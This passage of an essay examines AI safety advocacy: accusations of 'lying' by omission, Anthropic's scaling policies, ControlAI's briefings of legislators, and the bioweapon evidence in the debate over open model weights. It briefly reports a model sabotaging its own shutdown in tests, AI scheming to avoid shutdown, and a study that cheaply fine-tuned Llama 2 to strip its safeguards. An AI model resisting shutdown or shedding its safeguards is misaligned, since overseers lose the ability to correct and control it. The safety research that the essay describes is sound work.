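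Christiano's estimates of the danger were public. Eric Neyman, who disclosed that he worked for Christiano, pointed out in the comments that a campaign called ControlAI had sent a truck around Parliament Square in London playing a clip in which Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% and the overall chance of doom at 50%. ControlAI was campaigning against responsible scaling policies, and its website had not said who ran it. It later named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as its director. So people close to the accusers were using Christiano's frankness about the danger while the accusers complained of his silence about the remedy. A person can be open about one and quiet about the other, but "loudest silence" was a poor description of someone who had publicly given these estimates.

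Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is better evidence for the accusers. Three days after their post, Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're Not Ready*, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if companies soon built very advanced systems on something like the current path. He thought a pause, or a series of pauses with small steps between them, might reasonably last decades.

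Like Christiano, he was unsure about partial pauses. He thought a US law with real public support that stopped training runs larger than any so far would probably be good. A pause by executive order that the next president would cancel would probably be bad, since it might lead to a faster and more hostile race. RSPs appealed to him because people who thought the risks were small or distant could support them too. He noted that people could agree that some conditions would justify a pause without ruling out others.

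Karnofsky had been working for months to get companies to adopt these policies, and he wrote the post because people had asked him to say publicly whether he favoured a pause. He worried that others might confuse his lack of active advocacy "with opposition to outcomes I actually support". Leahy and Alfour had made nearly the same complaint. Karnofsky also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. One reader asked how much this explained his preference for RSPs over a pause, and said he was surprised by how quiet Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy had been since GPT-4's release that spring.

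Other replies were mixed. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years, but saw no great value in getting everyone to say so. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, doubted that the people accused believed what the post attributed to them. He said many of them thought that measures short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%. If he were running the United States, he said, he would probably slow development considerably, but given how little international coordination there was, he would mostly want safety standards resembling RSPs. Seth Herd described what he took to be the common view, that AGI development should be shut down but can't be, and that trying and failing might raise the odds of extinction, so people who hold this view don't know what to advocate.

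Most of the evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Leahy and Alfour made. Several prominent supporters of RSPs did think a halt would be best in an ideal world, and at least one of them had not said so clearly before people pressed him. But they also had reasons to doubt that campaigning for a halt would produce a good one, which the four-step reasoning leaves out. The person in step two gives up on a halt only because it isn't feasible, whereas Christiano and Karnofsky thought the versions governments were likely to attempt could do harm.

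### Whether "lie" is the right word

The post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can, where it was credited to Leahy and Gabe. In the most popular comment there, a reader named Daniel said that hiding a belief may mislead people and is arguably dishonest, but isn't what people generally call a lie. He thought Leahy and Gabe were defining a loaded word so that their opponents had to begin by defending themselves against it. Another reader replied that this was a way of avoiding the substance, and was somewhat annoyed that a complaint about style had become the top comment on a post about whether to halt AGI.

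Daniel Filan was right on the traditional definition of lying, and Leahy and Alfour's rule also counts far too much as lying. Filan pointed out that if he doesn't mention in a short conversation that he takes an iron supplement once a week, people will predictably assume that he doesn't, yet nobody would call him a liar. He appealed to Grice, arguing that his silence about the tablets implies nothing because nobody expects to hear about them.

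Joe Collman argued that the post's claim that people who hide their beliefs to gain influence are "lying for personal gain" was a lie by the post's own standard. Most readers would take the phrase to mean that such people are out for themselves, when they may sincerely want influence for everyone's benefit, so it predictably leads readers to believe something false.

Alfour answered his critics in a sequel, where he defined lying as communicating "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. By this definition, omission and misdirection count as lying, and so can an honest accident. He conceded that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer who is looking for your friend, and that people are entitled to lie about private matters the public has no right to know, such as whether a celebrity is gay. He used "liar" for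 someone who shows a pattern of such behaviour, even if only on one subject or only while working for a particular employer. He thought that honest people often end up repeating their group's evasions without noticing. His remedy was to move conversations into public, ask concrete questions and make evasive people face some social penalty. He wrote that standards have to be very high when the subject is human extinction.

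This is clearer than the first post but even further from ordinary usage, because most people think a liar at least knows she is misleading someone. One reader of the sequel asked Alfour to list his five most controversial political opinions, since by his definition omitting them would be a lie. Another asked who has to be able to predict the false belief. Listeners who could predict it would discount what they heard, and if the speaker has to predict it, nobody can lie by accident. Alfour allows silence about private life but not about extinction, which brings him close to the usual view that withholding information misleads when the audience could expect to be told.

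He could have said "misleading" instead of "lying" and kept almost all of his argument. People in the survey described earlier judged the two about equally bad, so the accusation would have lost little force and might have got more answers. Olivia Jimenez, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year before moving to Washington to work on AI policy, wished that someone else had made the same points less aggressively. She was disappointed that the comments focused much more on Conjecture's manner than on whether people should say publicly how worried they were.

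### Fifteen dollars and twenty

Daniel's other objection was that campaigning for a second-best policy can be honest. Someone might want a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. He wrote that this "isn't remotely dishonest" unless the campaigner misrepresents her preference for $20 elsewhere. Similarly, a person could think that a perfect society would pause AI development and still recommend RSPs to the society that exists.

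That seems right, and it shows that tactical advocacy isn't dishonest in itself. Few legislators asked for $15 will conclude that the campaigner would refuse $20.

The analogy is less useful for judging how RSP supporters described their proposal. Suppose the wage campaigner wanted $20 but called $15 the sensible middle way between doing nothing and the demands of the $20 extremists. Her words might be defensible, since $15 does lie between the present wage and $20, but her listener would naturally think that she considered $20 excessive. ARC's phrase "pragmatic middle ground" encourages the same kind of inference. Greenblatt pointed out that the phrase does not imply that nothing better exists. Collman answered that the problem was what the language suggested, and that ARC could simply have said that the choice between RSPs and a pause was complicated and needed more argument. Greenblatt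 then weakened the claim slightly, saying that the phrase "doesn't strongly imply" that nothing better exists, and agreed that ARC should have noted that its conclusion was not obvious.

A reader of Christiano's post wanted its admission about an ideal world repeated in ARC's own proposal, in every company's RSP and in every proposal for regulation, so that everyone with influence on policy would know it. Another reader objected that scientists harm a cause when they are forced to endorse extreme measures that would work only in theory, as if climate scientists had to declare that ending capitalism would solve climate change. But scientists can say in one paragraph that a measure would work and that they do not endorse it. Christiano and Karnofsky had written such paragraphs, but they had put them on forums where people who already worried about AI would see them. A senator's aide who read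 only ARC's proposal would not find them. Schneider had the same problem with the caveats in his books.

### A false picture of what a community believes

The part of the charge that holds up concerns the combined effect of many people being tactful. Suppose 60 of 100 specialists would choose a worldwide halt if they could have one. Ten say so in public. Another 40 publicly support RSPs, though 20 of these would privately prefer a halt. The remaining 50 say nothing. A legislator who goes by public statements counts 10 of 50 for a halt, or 20%, when the true figure is 60%. If those 20 RSP supporters each added one sentence saying they would choose a halt in an ideal world, the legislator would count 30 of 50, which matches the true 60%.

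These numbers are invented, and nobody had counted the real ones. None of the 20 has lied, and it is hard to say that any one of them has misled the legislator, who may never have wondered what that person would choose. But he will come to believe something false about the group, and he will use that belief against the ten people who spoke plainly, as Leahy and Alfour said was happening to them.

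The case against the group is stronger if some of its members discourage others from speaking. Eli Tyre had interviewed people in and around AI policy jobs while evaluating grants. He thought many of them promoted regulation by talking about AI-designed bioweapons, which they sincerely feared, and left out a takeover by AI, which they feared more. He did not call this lying, and he stressed that he was not closely involved in policy work. But he also found that established policy people worried about clumsy newcomers "poisoning the well" and wanted them to keep to safer subjects. He guessed that by all trying to stay inside the Overton window, these people were keeping it from moving. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), his dialogue with Jimenez, that for about five years the people working on governance had usually been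 the loudest in asking others to talk less about existential risk in public.

In that dialogue, Jimenez said that explaining takeover to officials takes a long time, and that she was often tempted to mention her real motive briefly and move on to misuse by terrorists and foreign adversaries, or to bioweapons and cyberattacks, which were closer to the policies she recommended. She agreed that she and her colleagues were "systematically misleading people" about how worried they were, meaning that the effect was misleading, not that anyone intended harm. Unlike the adviser in the half-hour briefing, she did mention her motive, but she thought her tone didn't convey her worry. An official who hears that AI has immense potential and immense risks won't guess that the speaker thinks everyone might die.

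Leahy and Alfour's critics often said that people who kept quiet about supporting a halt would be honest if asked directly. Habryka offered a counterexample from a Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters had asked about catastrophic projections for AGI, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, replied that he didn't know and that it was a difficult question. Matheny then listed useful steps, such as testing and audits by third parties. Habryka thought this response was badly misleading about what Matheny believed. Arthur Conmy watched the recording and thought the question was mainly about how soon AGI might arrive, in which case "I don't know" was a fair answer. Ben Pace also watched it and thought Matheny had avoided the subject but had not misled anybody.

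None of them had evidence of what Matheny privately thought. They inferred it from his career and acquaintances, and his "I don't know" could have been sincere. The example shows how hard it is to prove that someone is hiding a belief without some record of that belief.

Conjecture was itself accused of similar conduct. Habryka said that some months earlier Alfour had tried hard to get LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, because public criticism would make diplomacy with OpenAI more difficult. Jimenez had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture, but she too thought that Conjecture often left things out knowing this would mislead people. This doesn't make Conjecture's accusation against others false. But if people who later wrote so fiercely against tactical silence had recently practised it, that suggests the temptation is strong.

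### What became of the policies

Responsible scaling policies spread quickly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks and that these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Christiano had predicted that voluntary policies would make regulation easier, and he has been more right than the critics who expected them to replace regulation.

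In the 2023 comments, Collman asked why anyone was confident that an RSP would ever trigger a pause. He wrote that a company would always be able to argue that the danger was fairly high but that it wouldn't help "if only we pause". On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of its policy and dropped its commitment to pause on more or less these grounds. It argued that if it stopped while others did not, less careful developers would take the lead. Karnofsky, who by then worked on the policy at Anthropic, led the rewriting. Stronger safeguards that the company had once presented as its own obligations became recommendations for the whole industry, and they still are in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July.

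Williams and Freund point out that the old promise always had an escape clause. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and a footnote in the second extended this to cases where a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. This resembles the 2023 complaint on a smaller scale, because the statement was true but few people read the qualification, and the audience came away believing something more reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its word. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to prefer it. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and thought it better for the company to be open about that than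 to keep a promise it wouldn't follow.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the policy's threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on the models it expected to build, and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold. Under the new policy, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue its published safety goals but does not require it to stop. At the end of the month, however, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

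Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he now wants legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Someone who follows the four steps would say only that a halt was infeasible. Amodei also argues in his own name that a halt is undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, so he is disagreeing openly with Leahy and Alfour.

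Alfour, who devised the plan behind ControlAI's briefings of legislators, hasn't changed his position much either. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), he still blames policy organisations for caring too much about respectability and the Overton window. He now argues that most politicians have never heard of extinction risk from AI, so the first job is to tell them.

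## Briefing legislators with and without the word extinction

Advocates rarely publish what they tell politicians in private, which is one reason the 2023 accusation of lying was so hard to settle. Two accounts are unusually detailed. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, covers 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus (Akash Wasil) held with US congressional staff in May and June 2023, while working at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy non-profit. The other is from ControlAI, the group behind the truck in Parliament Square, which has been telling lawmakers outright since late 2024 that AI could cause human extinction.

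### One item on a longer list

Wasil went to Washington on his own initiative. He was helping CAIS answer a government request for comments on AI accountability, and he wanted to know what congressional staff thought of ideas such as licensing the most advanced systems. He first consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most of the people he asked in the field had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go. He emailed technology staffers cold and was impressed by how many replied.

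In a typical meeting, Wasil introduced CAIS, said he was focusing on global security risks from advanced AI, sketched his policy ideas and stopped for questions. During those weeks CAIS published its one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Wasil had helped draft it, and from then on he brought it up in meetings, where people often asked about extinction. He said less about how it might happen, and "typically didn't emphasize" loss of control, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or AI that improves itself. He says he didn't hide these dangers, but he put them in a longer list and rarely made them his main point. If he were doing it again, he would probably stress them more.

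Wasil's list is much less troubling than the half-hour briefing on terrorists and China, because a staffer who heard it knew that it included loss of control. She might have assumed that loss of control worried him about as much as the other items, but he doesn't say how he ranked them in 2023, so there is no evidence that she would have been wrong. He regrets where he put the emphasis but doesn't admit to concealing a fear.

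The light emphasis may still have affected what staff thought Congress should do. They often asked Wasil how to regulate AI without losing to China. In a later review of the post, he writes that Washington's standard response to a dangerous new technology is to make sure that America leads in it and that no adversary gets there first. He thinks this fails for AI mainly because of misalignment. An official who has heard only about "global security risks" has good reason to choose the standard response. By then, Wasil thought advocates no longer gained much by stressing that AI matters for national security, and he urged them to explain misalignment clearly and bring draft legislation.

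He also said the culture among AI safety people in Washington made it harder to be direct, by which he meant trying mainly to tell people what you think rather than what they will receive well. He was surprised by how strongly it discouraged him and his peers from doing this, and he believed it had slowed new policy work considerably. He conceded that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were fully direct, and he thought the worry about clumsy newcomers was reasonable, but that people took it too far.

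Judging by his own meetings, raising extinction seems to have done less harm than he had feared. He had expected staffers to laugh at it as science fiction, but some told him they were quite worried about "SkyNet-like AIs". He warns that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and won't tell them that a meeting was a waste of time. Many were glad that somebody else was working on the problem and had no plans to work on it themselves. By his count, about four staffers, or 6% to 8% of his meetings, cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill along.

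The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, took yet another approach. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, reported 406 congressional meetings in under two years. He says the group told staff openly about catastrophic risks, and that it most feared bioweapons, AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, and a gradual loss of human power. The group also hosted panels on subjects staffers already cared about, such as AI and music, mainly to meet people who would not otherwise have heard of it. This seems harmless, because the staffers got the discussion they came for and heard about the catastrophic risks when they agreed to a meeting.

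### Asking lawmakers to sign

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* is to design policies to stop the development of superintelligence, then tell everyone relevant in the democratic process about them and ask each person to take a position. The group's work in Britain is the best documented. Leticia García Martínez, who leads it, began by asking parliamentarians to back a short public statement. Staffers and MPs who saw the text early on all told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

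The people who gave this warning were wrong, though García Martínez admits that at times she had come to believe it herself. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met had backed the statement. By February 2026, according to her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she had given 140 first briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person or online and 14 to staff alone, and the statement had more than 100 supporters.

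She opens with ControlAI's main exhibit, the CAIS statement that Wasil helped draft, and lets lawmakers read the names under it, which include the heads of the leading AI companies. Some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She then explains that developers grow AI systems from data and do not understand how they work inside. She found that opening with the claim that AI could wipe out humanity invites the reply "How so?", which a policy adviser at a small organisation has little authority to answer.

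This seems a fair way to use the statement, as long as lawmakers know how old it is. Alfour concedes that it is almost three years old and that the people involved have been less explicit since. García Martínez's suggested wording for meetings includes the year, 2023, but the text that ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign does not.

That text is also milder than descriptions of it suggest. Its first sentence says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. A politician who thought all of them mistaken could sign that without saying anything false. The text then praises the benefits of specialised AI, says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. García Martínez says that supporters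 "acknowledged the concern" about extinction, which is about right. Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, says that they recognised superintelligence as a national security threat. That is also accurate, but speaking directly about extinction was supposed to replace the national security framing.

ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, so asking for regulation is a form of second-best advocacy. García Martínez says she moved on to the case for a ban as lawmakers came to understand the subject. The group states plainly on its website that it wants to prevent superintelligence, so an aide could learn this before the first meeting. ControlAI is therefore like the campaigner who asks for $15 and says elsewhere that she would prefer $20.

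### How much the signatures prove

The most detailed outside assessment comes from lgonza and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI. They disclose this conflict of interest and say that ControlAI commented on their draft. They count 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three people doing the work. The People's Pledge was one of the closest in speed among the eight British campaigns they chose for comparison. In 2011 it signed up 87 MPs in about a year for a referendum on the European Union, with political insiders as leaders and a sympathetic press.

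ControlAI's reported success rate is 48.5%, up from one in three in May 2025. The figure covers only politicians who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign. This is a sensible way to count, but briefings did not bring in every supporter. If all of the roughly 160 meetings had been first briefings, a 48.5% rate would have produced about 78 signatures, leaving some 47 people who signed by another route. The assessment credits emails from constituents with only 5 to 10 supporters.

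The 48.5% rate is weak evidence of how an average politician would respond, because lawmakers choose whether to meet ControlAI. Miotti says the group began by writing cold to all lawmakers in Britain, so most of those who never met it had presumably had the chance. The 125 supporters are about 9% of British parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400. Briefing all of them would bring the number of supporters to about 680 if the rest responded as the volunteers did, and leave it at 125 if none of the rest signed. The true number is presumably somewhere in between.

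The rise from a third to a half is also hard to interpret. García Martínez writes that after 40 to 50 people had signed, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and that MPs found it easier to join when people they trusted already had. People introduce colleagues they expect to be receptive, so the later audience was probably friendlier. The news was also changing, and she mentions that the spread of sexualised deepfakes had led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was adequate.

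David, a reader commenting on Alfour's essay, was unimpressed by the signatures. He counted 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the signatories and looked up five of them at random. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, David found either nothing about AI or remarks on deepfakes, "nudified" pictures and the climate effects of data centres. He cited a parliamentary motion from that month with 33 signatures as a sign that a fair number of MPs simply dislike AI and will sign things that criticise it. By May, about 46 members of the Commons, or 7%, had signed.

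But some supporters have done more than sign. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence, one about an international moratorium. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and 11 co-sponsors from three parties put forward an amendment that would let a minister order AI systems or data centres to shut down in an emergency. The amendment uses the national security framing, but it describes superintelligent systems as able to "escape human oversight" as well as compromise national security, so a reader can see that the AI itself is part of the danger. As of early May, the Commons had not yet considered it.

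These results are hard to compare with Wasil's. He worked in a different country two years earlier, met mostly junior staff, who can't sign anything on a legislator's behalf, and asked for no public commitment. ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, and lgonza puts the number of members at 18, but neither gives the share who took a public position. Nobody has randomly assigned lawmakers to a direct or an indirect briefing. The British campaign does, however, disprove the prediction that nobody would sign.

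### Extinction on page one

A single document can also combine directness about extinction with national security arguments. *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) provides materials that Alon Torres, a volunteer, prepared for meetings with congressional offices, using resources from ControlAI and from PauseAI, a protest group. The main item is a four-page handout, *AI Safety Briefing* (Torres, 2026). Its first page includes the full CAIS extinction statement above a list of signatories, and the claim that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence reliably aligned with human goals. The third page is entirely about misaligned behaviour, including a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 out of 100 runs.

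On the last page, the handout calls this "a national security emergency" and says the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence community should handle it. It argues that these bodies exist to prevent threats, have no mandate to promote industry, and can act faster than Congress could set up a new agency. It asks legislators to have them prohibit the most dangerous capabilities under their existing powers over dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses). It also proposes an international treaty with inspections.

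A legislator who reads all four pages will know what Torres fears and why Torres thinks the Pentagon should deal with it. The security argument reflects a choice about which officials to approach, so it does not disguise anything. The legal claim is weaker because the handout names no statute, and a power to control sensitive technology does not obviously include a power to forbid American companies to develop it.

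The pack includes a one-page card for the advocate to use during the meeting. *Meeting Cheat Sheet* (Torres, 2026) tells the advocate not to change the message to suit the audience or "lead with doom". These instructions are more compatible than they seem, because the card still puts the list of people who signed the extinction statement in the second minute of the meeting.

The card is weaker on accuracy. Its suggested reply to a legislator who says that experts disagree is that they disagree only about how risky AI is, between 10% and 50%, and about how soon, and that "even the floor is 10%". This is false. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, has dismissed these warnings for years, and many experts who take them seriously give odds well below 10%. The card also describes ControlAI's 140 British briefings as "congressional". A briefer who follows the card will be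 completely open about her fears but will leave the legislator with a false belief about what experts think. Expert opinion may matter more to his vote than which concern she privately ranks first.

### Alfour's spectre

In a February 2026 essay, Alfour draws a much larger conclusion from the British campaign. He divides the work into getting lawmakers' attention, informing them, persuading them to care and helping them to act. He thinks persuasion is the easiest part, because people want to stay alive and naturally care when they learn that experts fear extinction. He says most policy organisations behave as if persuasion were the hard part. Before ControlAI started its campaign, many experts told it that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction, and some recommended talking about "current issues" instead.

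Alfour's explanation is what he calls the Spectre, a dynamic that he says has grown out of people's fears, the movement's fondness for clever plans and its ties to AI companies. It steadily produces respectable alternatives to telling politicians about extinction. An investor worried about AI can put money into Anthropic, a programmer can join a company's safety department, and a policy specialist can join a think tank that almost never mentions extinction straightforwardly. Alfour grants that a person can defend any one of these choices, but he objects to the pattern, which he says has left the public and politicians hearing about the danger ten years too late.

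The British signatures support part of this, since they suggest that the experts who said politicians would not listen were too pessimistic, at least about Britain. But the signatures don't show that those experts were avoiding the subject out of fear or self-interest. The experts may just have guessed wrong. Alfour makes his theory harder to test by suggesting that readers whose first thought is "that's only valid in the UK" should ask themselves why they are looking for reasons to discount the evidence. It is reasonable to ask whether a method works in a different legislature, and questioning the reader's motives doesn't answer that.

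When David pressed him, Alfour argued from honesty. He said that for many people, it is bad and dishonest to believe in extinction risks, work at an AI policy organisation and "not make it abundantly clear". This is more plausible than his 2023 definition of lying, because it depends on the speaker's job, which affects what listeners can expect of her. But it doesn't depend on the question she was asked, so it seems about right for advice on a general AI law and too strict for a talk on screening DNA orders.

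ControlAI's own record complicates his case. Alfour says that before its present campaign the group ran short ones, including one on deepfakes, to get things going financially, and he treats this as time spent under the Spectre's influence. In the comments, Oliver Habryka called the deepfakes campaign misleading, saying it picked extreme statistics and made deepfakes look like a much bigger problem than they are. He guessed that the real motive was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anybody and said Habryka had never sent him the case against it. Alfour's account shows that ControlAI had financial reasons for choosing the subject, but not that the group thought deepfakes were harmless.

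Alfour may also be too optimistic about persuasion. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, agrees with him about the need to talk to politicians but thinks that a single conversation achieves almost nothing. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie (2026) cites a study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Such a small effect is hard to reconcile with a success rate of nearly half, unless signing ControlAI's statement takes very little persuasion. One of Alfour's readers suggested this, distinguishing endorsing a vague statement from passing a law that stops companies making a lot of money.

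### Who censors themselves

Segerie also provides the best recent evidence that organisations hold back, because some of it is about his own, CeSIA. He writes that almost all the think tanks whose members discuss extinction freely with him obscure the subject in public, and that CeSIA did too and still does to some extent. When CeSIA redesigned its website, somebody convinced the staff to remove the page about risks. He now thinks this was a mistake, though it made them look more institutional. He says the same about a campaign for international "red lines" on AI, which cut the detailed explanation of the risks from its FAQ.

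His other example involves about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed the call for red lines. Their joint submission to an international consultation refers repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" but never names one, not even cyberattacks. They wanted the document to gain them access to officials, and worried that officials would dismiss the whole letter if they disagreed with a risk it named. Segerie argued for two weeks that it should name the risks, then declined to sign, and CeSIA submitted its own text. Because he took part in the discussion, his account is good evidence of why the drafters didn't name any risks, but it is weaker evidence of how they privately rank them, since he doesn't identify the organisations and nobody else can check what they believe.

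Segerie thinks holding back is sometimes justified. He says a blunt account of extinction may be the wrong way to begin a first meeting if the recommendation doesn't depend on it. He also agrees with Wasil that directness has a drawback, because people invite CeSIA to technical and diplomatic meetings partly because it does not look like a campaign group.

He goes further than his evidence when he counts words. CeSIA collected the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance and searched them for particular terms:

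| Term | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | 518 | 34% |
| biorisk | 32 | 2% |
| superintelligence | 15 | 1% |
| artificial general intelligence | 15 | 1% |
| takeover | 1 | 0.1% |

According to a footnote, the search matched exact strings of letters, which makes the comparison lopsided. "Cyber" will normally also match "cybersecurity" and "cybercrime", while "takeover" misses submissions that warn of losing control of AI, or of human disempowerment, without using that word. Under the post, a commenter called cloud had a language model read every submission for discussion of loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or similar dangers. It found 108 such submissions, or 7%. The commenter quoted passages that don't contain the word "takeover", including one from the African Union about AI that might use "deception and scheming" to avoid shutdown, and one from the Machine Intelligence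 Research Institute warning of systems that their developers cannot reliably predict or correct.

Segerie accepted that his search was too narrow and added the 7% figure to the post. But he replied that loss of control and extinction are different, and had another model read the 64 submissions that his own software had tagged as being about AI pursuing its own goals. Only about nine, or 0.6% of all submissions, described the danger as extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. The two models sorted the texts by different criteria, and neither count comes with a check against a sample read by people. Still, the counts broadly agree that explicit mentions of extinction were very rare in the submissions, and that concern about loss of control was uncommon but far from absent.

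Segerie calls the low number of UN submissions that mention loss of control "itself the self-censorship dynamic", but self-censorship can't explain most of the submissions that leave it out. He estimates that AI safety governance has about 45 non-technical organisations. Even if all of them had written to the UN without mentioning loss of control, they would account for only 45 of the 1,426 submissions in which the commenter's model found no such concern, or about 3%. The other 97% came from people who may never have thought about loss of control, may think it unlikely, or may have written about the problem they work on. Segerie's own experience also suggests unfamiliarity, since he says that most influential policymakers have probably never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

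Segerie says that the ten or so organisations behind the joint letter take catastrophic risk seriously in private. For nearly all the other submissions, the only evidence is that the word "extinction" is missing.

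## Bioweapon warnings in the debate over open models

The half-hour briefing example assumed that what the adviser said about bioweapons was true. In November 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn accused a group of advocates who wanted limits on publishing AI models of presenting weak evidence about bioterrorism as though it were strong. Nate Soares later objected to leading with bioweapons, but his complaint was about stressing the wrong danger and would stand even if the evidence were strong.

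A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it.

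In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued for limits on releasing model weights. They granted that publishing weights lets outsiders inspect a model, speeds up research and spreads control of AI beyond a few companies. But nobody can take a release back. Users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, and people with bad intentions have no reason to install a safer update. They thought the risks might outweigh the benefits for some very capable models likely to appear soon. They recommended risk assessments before release, gradual or supervised access, and government oversight.

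They worried mainly that people would use such models to build biological and chemical weapons or to mount cyberattacks. They also mentioned a risk they called more speculative, that models might evade monitoring, acquire money and computing power without permission, or copy their own weights elsewhere. So they did not hide the possibility of AI acting on its own, though their chapter on risks is mostly about malicious people.

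### Three papers from 2023

Seger and colleagues relied on other researchers' work for evidence that AI could help bioterrorists. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a classroom exercise at MIT in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and pointed the groups to published laboratory methods. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make viruses that could cause a pandemic "widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

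They were more careful later in the paper, writing that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one if someone tried. In the methods section, they described the work as a classroom exercise, "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments".

Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which Seger and colleagues also cited, is an overview and includes no experiment. Sandbrink reasoned that chatbots could lower the barriers to misuse, but left open how much better they were than search engines at teaching people about relevant subjects.

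Another experiment appeared that October in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). Several of the researchers worked at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who had also co-written the classroom paper. The researchers asked 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to play a bioterrorist who is open about his intentions and wants to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Each participant questioned a version of Llama 2 with Meta's safeguards and another, nicknamed Spicy, that had been fine-tuned for about $200 to remove them. Training the original model had cost roughly $5 million.

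The ordinary version almost always refused to help, and Spicy nearly always tried. Nobody gathered enough information to obtain the virus in the one to three hours available, though one person came very close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, however good the safeguards. They conceded that current models had arguably not reached the point where open release did more harm than good, and proposed making developers who release weights liable for catastrophes and requiring them to carry insurance.

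### The missing comparison

1a3orn's *Propaganda or Science* (2023) reviews every citation about biological risk in Seger and colleagues' paper, plus the October experiment, and finds no good evidence in any of them. It applies two tests. The principle of substitution requires evidence that AI provides information people cannot easily get some other way, since there is no point in stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder when an encyclopaedia does. The blocker principle requires evidence that lack of information is what stops people from making bioweapons. For atomic bombs, the chief obstacle is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

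Neither experiment had a control group that could use only the internet. Gopal and colleagues compared two versions of the same model. Their result shows that safeguards matter and that removing them is cheap, but it doesn't show how much Spicy improved on a search engine, especially as participants could also search the web.

Without that comparison, researchers would see much the same result whether or not AI helps. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that chatbots give novices much more help than a search engine. He reads that people with a chatbot learned a good deal about obtaining a virus. He would expect this 90% of the time if chatbots add a lot, and 80% of the time if they add nothing, because the facts are online anyway. By Bayes' rule, his 20% should become

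(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22%

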